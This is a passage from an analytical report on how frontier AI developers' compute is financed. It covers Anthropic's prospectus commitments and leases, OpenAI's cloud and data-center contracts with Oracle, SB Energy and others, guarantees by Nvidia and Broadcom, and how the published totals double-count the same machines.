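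News reports agree on most of these figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) matches the rounded $8.9 billion from Global Data Center Hub. But Kahn reported that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the same six months on computing and infrastructure for research and development alone. That is more than the total reported for all computing and infrastructure, so the $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.

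At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun, according to Global Data Center Hub. By June 30, 2026, the purchase commitments had almost quintupled, and the leases that had not begun had risen more than sixfold to $321.4 billion. Those leases begin between 2026 and 2028. A lease adds nothing to expense before it starts, so none of the $321.4 billion paid for computers that Anthropic used in the first half of 2026.

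Some of the total may not be for computers. Anthropic's stated strategy is to secure data center space early and put off the larger spending on accelerators, so a building lease can enter the total long before Anthropic chooses the chips. Anthropic expects its capex, leases and other commitments to grow, according to the prospectus.

Short-term contracts do the opposite, adding a lot to current expense and little to long-term commitments. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expense rose 77% from the previous quarter to $9.863 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents. Without the $5 billion of short-term capacity, the expense would have been about $4.9 billion, less than the second quarter's total of about $5.6 billion, so short-term contracts probably account for most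 of the increase. The June commitments alone would have given little warning of it.

Growth is steadier over a longer period. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), an Epoch AI comparison of the two largest renters, found that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. First-half expense in the prospectus was 3.8 times what it had been a year earlier, which fits this trend.

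OpenAI still spends more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's expense for the first nine months was $18.8 billion. Neither growth rate measures how quickly the amount of computing grew, because computing also became more expensive in 2026.

### Why the published totals differ

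Before Anthropic filled in its own total, reporters and analysts added up different sets of contracts.

| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases from the main suppliers |
| More than $600 billion | Parekh | About $450 billion of cloud contracts and more than $160 billion of TPU leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Parekh, Kahn | Cloud contracts, TPU leases and, in Parekh's account, up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation |
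| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rough total of commitments from the October prospectus |
| About $895.4 billion | Rijo | Signed purchase commitments and leases |

The $750 billion figure came from a draft that *The Wall Street Journal* saw before the public filing. Parekh's (2026) October breakdown in *AI* shows that about a fifth of it was not yet under contract. The table leaves out press totals of $542 billion and $567 billion. In the prospectus, Anthropic estimated that TPU computing for 2028 to 2031 would cost $125 billion to $150 billion, but it left that range out of its own table of commitments. The press totals differ by the same $25 billion, so they are probably about $417 billion of other commitments plus the low and high ends of the TPU range.

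*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the $800 billion without a breakdown. The purchase commitments, the leases not yet begun and the later agreements add up to a similar figure, $832 billion. Global Data Center Hub warns against adding the filing's measures together because they overlap. The $245 billion in later agreements includes amended agreements as well as new ones, and an amendment can replace a commitment that the June figures already include.

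Adding individual deals to these lines would create larger overlaps. The TPU leases that had not begun by June 30 should already be part of the $321.4 billion. A single cloud supplier's contract may be partly a lease and partly a purchase commitment, so its headline value can be split between two lines. Commitments also become expenses over time, so adding the third quarter's $9.863 billion to the June commitments would count some payments twice.

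The November total avoids most of this because Anthropic calculated it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the total includes purchase commitments and leases signed before and after September 30, and that nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure. The total is $63 billion higher than the sum of the October lines. The amendment raised Google's cloud commitment from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, which explains about $7 billion of the difference. The rest could come from other new contracts or from leases that had already begun, which the October line for future leases left out.

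The total is also less certain than a debt of the same size. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes from contracts that have termination rights or depend on conditions being met before service starts, such as the supplier finding financing or getting permits. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that only about $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion is due in the first twelve months. If a supplier can't finance its data center, Anthropic may get no computers from it and owe nothing.

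The total can leave out payments that have no fixed minimum. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power agreements require it to pay the full cost of fuel, with no cap. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center company's payments for power. This guarantee is neither a lease nor a purchase commitment, and Anthropic pays only if the other company fails to.

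The payments extend over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the latest total is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The $380.9 billion due between October 2027 and December 2030 averages about $117 billion a year, and the $449 billion due from 2031 to 2045 averages about $30 billion a year. Much of the later money is probably for buildings and power, since Anthropic's TPU leases last five years.

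### What a lease reveals about training

A lease is good evidence that a developer has particular machines at its disposal, because the supplier can't freely swap them for others and the developer gets nearly all of their use. A purchase commitment is weaker evidence, although a supplier with a right to swap machines may leave the same ones in place for years. But when a company publishes only a total for its leases, outsiders can't tell how much is for chips and how much is for buildings.

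Whether the machines can work together also doesn't affect whether a contract is a lease under ASC 842. If a developer leases five halls in five states, each hall is an identified asset that the developer controls. The accounts would look much the same if the five halls stood side by side on one fast network. Conversely, if a cloud company owns two equivalent clusters of 100,000 chips and keeps a substantive right to move the developer between them, the contract would be a purchase commitment, even though either cluster could handle a very large training run.

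A lease also doesn't show that a developer trains models on the machines. Because the developer has the right to direct their use, it can train a model in March, serve customers in April and run experiments in May without changing the classification. Readers need separate information to find out how it divides its machines among these uses. Anthropic has started to publish some. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its computing.

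## Who pays for the clusters OpenAI uses

OpenAI has not published accounts like those in Anthropic's prospectus, so outsiders have to work out what it pays from its suppliers' disclosures and from press reports. Several of those suppliers may report spending on the same machines. To find out whose capex stands behind a cluster, it helps to separate six roles:

- The building owner pays for construction and collects rent.
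- The chip owner buys the accelerators and the servers and networking around them.
- Lenders advance money to either owner and expect repayment out of the rent.
- The operator runs the building or the computers from day to day.
- The user decides what the computers do and pays for them.
- The loss bearer absorbs the cost if the user stops paying.

When OpenAI rents computers in a data center that Microsoft built, Microsoft owns the building and the chips, operates both, and bears most of the loss if OpenAI defaults. At other sites, four or five companies split these roles. Only the owners of the building and the chips record capital expenditure, and OpenAI owns neither at its largest site.

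### Abilene, Texas

The Abilene campus is the first site of Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI announced in January 2025. It has eight buildings and needs up to 1.2 gigawatts of power. The developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital raised $15 billion in debt and equity to build it, according to TechSpot. JPMorgan provided $9.6 billion in loans. If those loans are part of the $15 billion, the other $5.4 billion came from investors or other lenders.

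The chips cost far more than the buildings. Oracle committed about $40 billion to Nvidia hardware for the site, reportedly some 400,000 GB200 units. Each unit contains two Blackwell accelerators, so heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* puts the total at 800,000. That is $50,000 per accelerator, the same as in the illustrative run. But with 800,000 accelerators, the campus would have only 1.5 kilowatts for each, and SemiAnalysis's figure for the newer GB300 is 2.1. At 2.1 kilowatts each, the campus could power about 570,000 accelerators, and the price would be $70,000 each.

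It is less clear who rents the buildings. TechSpot reports that OpenAI holds a fifteen-year lease on the whole campus, but other evidence suggests the tenant is Oracle. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which draws on reporting by The Information, describes lenders offering much better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) quotes a November 20, 2026 statement in which Oracle refers to "our Abilene campus." Most likely, Crusoe and Blue Owl rent the buildings to Oracle, which installs the chips and sells the computing to OpenAI.

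The price OpenAI pays for Abilene is not public, but its largest Oracle contract allows a rough estimate. That contract is worth $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 GW, an average of $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, Abilene would cost OpenAI $16 billion a year, or $80 billion over five years. The buildings and chips together cost about $55 billion, which leaves $25 billion for electricity, interest, staff and profit. This is only an estimate by analogy, since heise online treats the 4.5 GW as additional to Abilene. The rate may also be too low, because it assumes that all 4.5 GW is available from the first day, and Oracle will deliver it gradually.

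In its November statement, Oracle said that Abilene was nearly complete and that OpenAI had trained a model it called Astra-6 there. OpenAI therefore didn't need the finished campus to train a frontier model. How much of the campus can work on a single model depends on the network between the buildings.

### If OpenAI stops paying

The table assumes that Oracle is the tenant at Abilene.

| Party | Role | Position after a default by OpenAI |
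|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Chip owner, tenant, operator of the computers | Loses OpenAI's payments, keeps the chips, still owes rent |
| Crusoe and Blue Owl | Building owners | Lose nothing while Oracle pays |
| JPMorgan | Lender on the buildings | Loses only if the rent stops and the buildings are worth less than the debt |
| Oracle's lenders | Lenders behind the chips | Lose only if Oracle cannot repay them |
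| Nvidia | Seller of the chips | Keeps what Oracle has paid, loses future orders |
| OpenAI | User | Loses the computers and may owe damages |

Suppose OpenAI has a five-year contract with Oracle at $16 billion a year and defaults after two years. Oracle loses $48 billion of expected payments. If it immediately finds customers who will pay 70% of the old price, it recovers $33.6 billion and is short by $14.4 billion. If finding them takes a year, it is short by $25.6 billion.

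Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, argued in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025) that Oracle could use the capacity for other work, such as training AI for its database customers. The rise in rental prices in 2026 supports this view. But OpenAI is more likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and a default would put several gigawatts of computers on the market at once.

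Even if OpenAI pays every bill, Oracle has the same problem as Anthropic: its contracts run for different lengths of time. A five-year customer contract would leave Oracle without a committed user for ten years of a fifteen-year building lease.

If OpenAI holds the lease itself, as TechSpot reports, the building owners lose their rent as soon as OpenAI defaults. JPMorgan's protection then depends on how much the buildings are worth to another tenant. Assuming the other $5.4 billion is all equity, the buildings' value could fall to 36% below their cost before the bank lost any of its loan.

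Oracle is a weaker guarantor than the other hyperscalers. According to SiliconANGLE, its debt was 427% of its equity in September 2025, compared with 32% for Microsoft. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that Oracle had $664 billion of contracted but undelivered work at the end of August 2026, almost ten times its annual revenue. OpenAI's $300 billion could be up to 45% of that undelivered work.

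Oracle announced in November that it had all the funding it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract, after selling $20 billion of debt and shares. The funding includes vendor financing, in which suppliers lend to their customer or let it pay later, so some of them would share the loss if Oracle failed. With this money, Oracle can build the data centers, but OpenAI may still be unable to afford the rent. Oracle doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year.

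### The signed contracts

OpenAI's main supply agreements as of early December 2026 are either contracts for working computers or leases of buildings that still need chips.

| Supplier | Value | Term | Capacity | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | About five years | 4.5 GW | Nvidia |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | $138 billion | Seven years for $38 billion, eight years for $100 billion | About 2 GW of Trainium, plus Nvidia systems | Nvidia and Trainium |
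| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Several years | Not disclosed | Nvidia |
| Cerebras | At least $10 billion | Through 2028 | 750 MW | Wafer Scale Engine 3 |
| TensorWave | Not disclosed | Six years | 457 MW | AMD MI455X |
| SB Energy, Milam County, Texas | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 1.2 GW | Building lease |
| SB Energy, Pike County, Ohio | Not disclosed separately | 20 years | 8 GW | Building lease |

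The Microsoft commitment dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The $22.4 billion CoreWeave figure combines three contracts signed in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI wants the Cerebras machines for inference that needs very fast responses, so they add little to its training capacity.

TensorWave, a neocloud that uses only AMD chips, is the newest supplier. According to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026), the company will reserve its machines for OpenAI and expects to deliver the first in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. Building and equipping 457 MW would take about $21 billion at Abilene's cost per gigawatt. TensorWave raised $350 million in its June funding round, so other companies will have to provide nearly all the money. OpenAI's promise to pay is probably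 the main thing TensorWave can offer them.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion, at face value and including maximum amounts. Parekh gave a similar figure, $750 billion, in September. The contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave come to $710.4 billion, which leaves $20 billion of AIStockWire's total for Cerebras and any others.

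The total can't include the SB Energy leases at close to their stated value. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026), SB Energy, a data center developer controlled by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, reported a $439 billion backlog of contracted work, including $430 billion from data centers. Most of that comes from OpenAI. Adding it to the computing contracts would bring OpenAI's commitments to about $1.1 trillion, though the leases run into the late 2040s. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SB Energy calls its backlog "a hypothetical estimate" and expects only about $1 billion of it to become revenue within 24 months.

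OpenAI's current spending is much lower than these totals suggest. Greg Brockman put its spending on all computing in 2026 at $50 billion, which is less than the $60 billion a year that the Oracle contract alone averages. Spread evenly over six years, $730.4 billion would be $122 billion a year, about two and a half times the 2026 figure. OpenAI would reach that level in 2027 if its spending tripled again. But its annualized revenue was only approaching $50 billion at the end of September, so it needs much more revenue or outside money to meet these commitments.

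OpenAI may be able to reduce its commitments. According to AIStockWire, most of its contracts, measured by value, have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $730.4 billion in contracts is take-or-pay.

### Announced intentions

Some of OpenAI's best-known deals were preliminary agreements, not supply contracts. In September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion as the capacity came into use. In December, Nvidia's finance chief confirmed that they had not completed a definitive agreement. By early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia was moving toward a $30 billion stake in OpenAI that didn't depend on deployments. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Broadcom for 10 GW of custom accelerators was a term sheet, which outlines a deal and is usually not binding.

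AMD and OpenAI signed a definitive agreement in October 2025 for 6 GW of AMD chips, but someone still has to buy and house them. TensorWave is the first neocloud that AMD and OpenAI have publicly named to do this, and its 457 MW is less than 8% of the total.

The $500 billion associated with Stargate was an investment target. SoftBank and OpenAI were each to hold 40% of a joint venture, but by mid-2025 the venture had reportedly signed no contracts for new buildings, and Oracle and OpenAI were building without it. OpenAI has since used the Stargate name for all its data center projects.

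The gigawatts in these announcements overlap because some deals are for chips and others are for data centers to house them. TensorWave's 457 MW is part of AMD's 6 GW. OpenAI was getting its Nvidia chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle in late 2025, so a gigawatt at an Oracle site could also have counted toward Nvidia's 10 GW.

### Milam County and the plan to own data centers

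OpenAI tried to become a data center owner in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, its employees looked for sites that could support campuses of 800 MW to 1.2 GW, and executives discussed a separate Stargate company that would build data centers and lease them back to OpenAI. The plan failed because lenders would have charged OpenAI much higher interest than a company with better credit. On a $15 billion loan, each additional percentage point costs $150 million a year.

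OpenAI planned to make a site in Milam County, Texas, its first self-built data center. SoftBank wanted to develop and own the site, and the two companies negotiated for weeks in the autumn of 2025. Under the compromise they announced in January 2026, SB Energy builds, owns and operates the site, and OpenAI supplies the design and leases 1.2 GW of capacity. OpenAI and SoftBank also each invested $500 million in SB Energy, according to OpenAI (2026).

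OpenAI reportedly controls the design of the racks, the cooling, the power equipment and the connections between chips. It can therefore plan the site for large training runs from the start, which a tenant in a finished building can't do. But a building designed for one developer may be harder to rent to another tenant.

The January announcement describes a data center lease but does not name a buyer for the accelerators. Filling 1.2 GW would take about 570,000 accelerators at 2.1 kilowatts each, which would cost about $29 billion at $50,000 each. The Milam lease covers only space and power, so OpenAI would still have to buy the accelerators, lease them from a special-purpose vehicle, or bring in a cloud company.

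OpenAI still owned no data center in early 2026, and SB Energy had none in operation when it filed for a stock-market listing in September. SB Energy's first two sites were under construction. One is in Milam County, and the other is the Cosmos campus near Austin, which is for SoftBank, according to the prospectus quoted in Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). Some press reports also assigned Cosmos to OpenAI.

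### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to lease 8 GW of SB Energy's planned 10 GW campus in Pike County, Ohio, for twenty years, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus. By September, it had not started construction, and the gas-fired power plant that the campus needs had neither financing nor permits.

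OpenAI's credit was again a problem, and this time Nvidia agreed to provide guarantees of up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 GW (Nvidia 2026). If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia must cover defined portions of the rent and power payments. The guarantees take effect in nine phases as SB Energy completes the buildings. The first phase is expected in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent and ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

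In return, the site will use Nvidia systems almost exclusively. According to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said each generation of hardware there could mean about 1.5 million GPUs and $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At Nvidia's current gross margin of 75%, the company would earn $112 billion to $150 billion in gross profit from a single generation, which is more than the maximum it could owe under the guarantees. But a default would probably also end the chip orders that were supposed to justify the risk.

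The 8 GW lease is signed, but the guarantee covers only part of the campus, and about half the capacity still lacks credit support. Nvidia can choose to support roughly another 3.8 GW. If it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026).

Other electricity customers can also lose money if a developer abandons a project after a utility has built power lines for it. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need, and that in November it pledged financial assurances to protect other customers from cancellations and delays. These costs may not appear in the price of a computing contract.

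### How a supplier's investment comes back

Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and OpenAI spent much of it on Microsoft's cloud. Suppose a supplier buys $10 billion of a developer's shares and the developer spends all the money renting the supplier's computers. The supplier gets its cash back, less the cost of providing the service. It also reports $10 billion of revenue and still owns the shares. The developer has in effect paid for the computing with shares, which leaves its earlier shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

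Computing that a developer gets this way still belongs in its training budget at full price, but that price is hard to know. If the two companies negotiate the shares and the computing together, the supplier can overpay for the shares and overcharge for the computing. A rental price based on what unrelated customers pay avoids this problem.

Nvidia buys shares in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle pays Nvidia for chips. Only part of Nvidia's money returns to it this way. In the Abilene estimate, chips account for half of what OpenAI pays over five years, so if OpenAI spent a $30 billion investment from Nvidia entirely on such capacity, about $15 billion would correspond to Nvidia sales. Oracle has to buy the chips before OpenAI starts paying for them, so much of OpenAI's money goes to repay Oracle's lenders.

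SB Energy and OpenAI also have a circular arrangement. OpenAI received warrants (rights to acquire shares on set terms) for becoming an anchor tenant at Milam County, and SB Energy valued them at $5.5 billion at the end of June, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026). Once the leases begin, SB Energy will treat the warrants' cost as a discount on the rent, so OpenAI will effectively pay less than the headline rent. The size of the discount is uncertain because the warrants vest in stages after the listing, as SB Energy reaches certain market values. SB Energy was considering postponing the listing until December or later, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. 李's *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证* reports that SB Energy also agreed to buy at least $50 million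 of OpenAI's software and services by 2028.

Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) describes critics' worry that circular deals make demand for AI look greater than it is. Cape Fear Advisors replies that such arrangements are common in industries that need capital before they can earn revenue. OpenAI's revenue of nearly $50 billion a year is good evidence that most of the demand is real. A $30 billion investment from Nvidia is also enough to pay for only about 4% of OpenAI's signed computing contracts.

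The more serious problem is that the same companies are exposed to OpenAI in several ways. If OpenAI failed after the Ohio campus opened, Nvidia would lose future chip orders and the value of its OpenAI shares just as it had to start paying OpenAI's rent. Investors already seem to link the suppliers' fortunes to OpenAI's. On October 8, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had circulated earlier. That day CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%, although other news may have contributed.

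### Counting the same machines twice

At Abilene, four figures describe largely the same buildings and chips.

| Figure | Amount | Company that reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $15 billion | The building owners, as capex |
| Chip purchases | $40 billion | Oracle, as capex |
| Chip sales | $40 billion | Nvidia, as revenue |
| Five years of computing | About $80 billion (estimate) | OpenAI, mostly as expense |

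Adding the companies' figures together gives $175 billion for a campus that cost $55 billion to build and equip. That total counts some of the spending more than once, because Oracle's chip purchase is also Nvidia's sale, and OpenAI's payments cover both the chips and the rent on the buildings. The campus required $55 billion in capital, and OpenAI pays $80 billion to use it.

Industry totals can also lead to double counting. S&P Global Ratings expects the largest hyperscalers' investment in AI infrastructure to exceed $1.3 trillion by 2027, according to Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon will use part of their investment to build capacity for OpenAI, so adding OpenAI's $730.4 billion of contracts to the total would count that capacity twice. Adding Oracle's $664 billion of undelivered work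 to OpenAI's commitments would likewise count the contract between the two companies twice.

Capex from different suppliers can usually be added together, since suppliers such as CoreWeave and Oracle pay for different chips. But some companies, including Microsoft, count finance leases in the capex they announce. If Microsoft leases a neocloud's data center under a finance lease, both companies' figures can include the same building.

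## Who pays for the clusters Anthropic uses

Anthropic's clusters are easier to trace than OpenAI's because Anthropic's prospectus gives the minimum payments and exit terms of its largest contracts. Cloud companies supply the accelerators for much of its capacity, and Anthropic pays to use them. For a growing share, it leases the accelerators from investors and the buildings from landlords.

### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

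The minimums below come from the November 2 amendment to the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Term | Accelerators | Owner of the accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | TPU | Google |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Trainium | Amazon |
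| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Nvidia | Microsoft, or companies that rent to it |

The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, less than a third of everything Anthropic has committed to pay. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic must pay the difference if it buys less than the minimum. If it bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would owe another $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

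According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can end one of these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the problem, not because Anthropic needs fewer computers. It can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. That right could matter soon, since Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. If Microsoft uses rented chips to serve Anthropic, the capex for those chips belongs to the company Microsoft rents them from.

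Amazon designs and owns the Trainium chips, and it built Project Rainier, a group of Trainium data centers, for Anthropic. The current agreement provides up to 5 GW of new capacity, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic must pay at least $110 billion, which would not buy nearly that much capacity. 22V Research (2026) puts recent cloud deals for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems at about $16 million per megawatt per year, and at that price 5 GW would cost $800 billion over ten years. Halving the price, because Trainium is probably cheaper, and halving the average capacity, because Amazon will deliver it gradually, still gives $200 billion.

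Anthropic expects to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing for 2028 to 2031, on top of Google's minimum. Google is only one of the providers, so not all of this money will go to Google or pay for chips that Google owns.

### Smaller suppliers

Anthropic rents Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceX and has also signed with several smaller companies. The figures for Nscale, Volta, Riot and AMD come from Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*, and those for Akamai and CoreWeave from Cape Fear Advisors.

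| Supplier | Value | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale | $45 billion | Cloud computing |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Cloud services |
| Volta | $10 billion | Data center in Norway |
| Riot Platforms | $9.1 billion | Computing deal lasting 20 years |
| CoreWeave | $6.8 billion | Cloud computing over several years |
| AMD | $5 billion | Servers |

In the cloud deals, the supplier normally provides the chips. Riot's twenty-year term suggests the company mostly provides buildings and power, since no chip stays competitive that long. The AMD deal could be an exception to Anthropic's usual practice. If Anthropic buys the servers itself, the $5 billion will count as its own capex, about ten times its total capex for the first half of 2026.

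TeraWulf owns the Kentucky campus that Anthropic is leasing for twenty years, but someone else has to supply the computers. TeraWulf will deliver about 401 MW of space there between late 2027 and early 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

These deals are hard to check from both sides. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found eighteen relationships. Only four of them, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX, appear by name on both sides. The prospectus doesn't mention Akamai, an $11.6 billion supplier whose own filings name Anthropic, so an outsider who reads only the developer's accounts can miss it.

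### The company that leases TPUs to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Broadcom (2026) announced a financing platform with two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone. It is meant to provide more than 20 GW of computing to AI developers by the end of 2028. The first deal, worth $35 billion, pays for more than 1 GW for Anthropic. It works as follows:

1. Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo, sets up a special-purpose vehicle, which raises money from lenders and shareholders.
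2. The vehicle buys TPUs, which Google designs with Broadcom's help and Broadcom supplies.
3. The vehicle leases the chips to Anthropic, and Fluidstack houses them at its sites.
4. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle can sell the chips. If the sale doesn't raise enough, Broadcom pays the rest of what the vehicle owes to the senior lenders.

The lenders hold three classes of notes, two senior and one junior. Augment listed the planned amounts before the deal closed, InforCapital gives the final size of the two senior classes, and Quartz (2026) gives the interest rates and the size of the junior class.

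| Notes | Planned | Final | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| A2 | $25 billion | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Total | $35.5 billion | $34.5 billion | | |

So the reported $36 billion and the announced $35 billion are the same deal before and after the A2 notes shrank by about $1 billion. The guaranteed notes add up to $30 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors puts Broadcom's guarantee at $29 billion. Rounding could explain the difference if the two classes of notes were about $5.6 billion and $23.8 billion. Apollo (2026) describes a schedule under which the vehicle borrows the money over several years.

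Broadcom's promise makes the debt cheaper. The A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less than the B notes, which saves about $660 million a year on $24 billion. Some of the difference reflects the A2 holders' earlier claim on the chips, but lenders are also relying on Broadcom's credit instead of Anthropic's.

The vehicle owns the chips, so its shareholders gain or lose depending on the chips' value when the lease ends. Until then, Anthropic's rent covers most of the chips' fall in value, unless there is a default. Suppose a default occurs when the vehicle still owes $20 billion on the A notes and $3 billion on the B notes, and the used chips sell for $12 billion. If the A holders are repaid first, they receive the $12 billion from the sale and $8 billion from Broadcom. The B holders lose $3 billion, and the shareholders lose their entire investment.

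Broadcom could probably afford such a loss. On May 3, 2026, it had $19.6 billion in cash, less than the full guarantee, but its operations had generated $18.8 billion in the previous six months, according to its quarterly report. But it would be paying when used chips were cheap, and probably when orders for new ones were falling.

In an ordinary cloud contract, the cloud company would buy the chips with its own money, then house, power and repair them, and find another customer for them after a default. Here Anthropic has to coordinate separate companies for the chips, the building and the operations. Investors and a chip supplier bear the loss from a default.

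### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's program for leasing chips and having partners run them in dedicated facilities. The partners secure land, power and buildings, and manage the sites. The first of these data centers opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. Anthropic expects the program to supply a growing share of its computing and reduce its dependence on cloud companies that are also its competitors.

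Anthropic's partners raise most of the money for the clusters it uses. Anthropic announced its data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York as a "$50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure," but its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026, when sites were due to open, was less than 1% of that amount. In August, Macquarie (2026), an Australian financial group, announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. Funds managed by Macquarie will own the company together with GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund.

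The main attraction is cost. 22V Research estimates that a powered shell, a building with a power connection but no computers, costs about $2 million per megawatt per year, one-eighth the price of a full cloud service. The table uses that figure to estimate the cost of 1 GW over five years, assuming that the chips cost $35 billion, that the rent repays this sum in equal yearly payments at 6% interest, and that electricity costs $70 per MWh.

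| Cost of 1 GW for five years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chips | $35.0 billion |
| Interest on the chips | $6.5 billion |
| Powered shell | $10.0 billion |
| Electricity | $3.1 billion |
| Total under Anthropic Direct | $54.6 billion |
| Full cloud service at $16 million per megawatt per year | $80.0 billion |

The remaining $25.4 billion has to cover cooling equipment, repairs, the operator's fee and the return to the vehicle's shareholders, and Anthropic saves whatever is left. The comparison is rough because the cloud price is for Nvidia systems and the chip price is for TPUs, which may do more work per megawatt than Nvidia's systems, or less. If a 90-day training run could use the whole gigawatt, it would cost about $2.7 billion under Anthropic Direct, before those extra costs, and $3.9 billion in the cloud.

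The program is already much larger than the Apollo deal. Forlini reports that Anthropic's rent over the five-year leases totals $125.2 billion, excluding interest. At $35 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 3.6 GW, which is close to the 3.5 GW or so of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom that inter.capital lists. However, Earnings Beat's summary of Broadcom's June results puts the capacity for Anthropic at another 5 GW from 2027.

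### Does a five-year lease amount to ownership?

There is a good argument for treating the leased chips as Anthropic's own. The five-year lease covers most of a chip's useful life, and Anthropic chooses what runs on the chips and owes the rent even if they sit idle. If it had borrowed $35 billion and bought the chips, it would have made similar payments and faced much the same risk of having too little work for them. But it would also have recorded $35 billion of capex, so reported capex is a poor measure of how much computing power Anthropic controls.

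The argument against treating the chips as Anthropic's own property starts with their value after year five, which belongs to the vehicle unless Anthropic has an option to buy them. On a six-year straight-line schedule, $35 billion of chips would still be worth $5.8 billion then, and high rents could make them worth considerably more. Anthropic also can't sell the chips when it needs cash or use them as security for a loan. The buildings are even less like its own property, because their owners can eventually rent them to somebody else.

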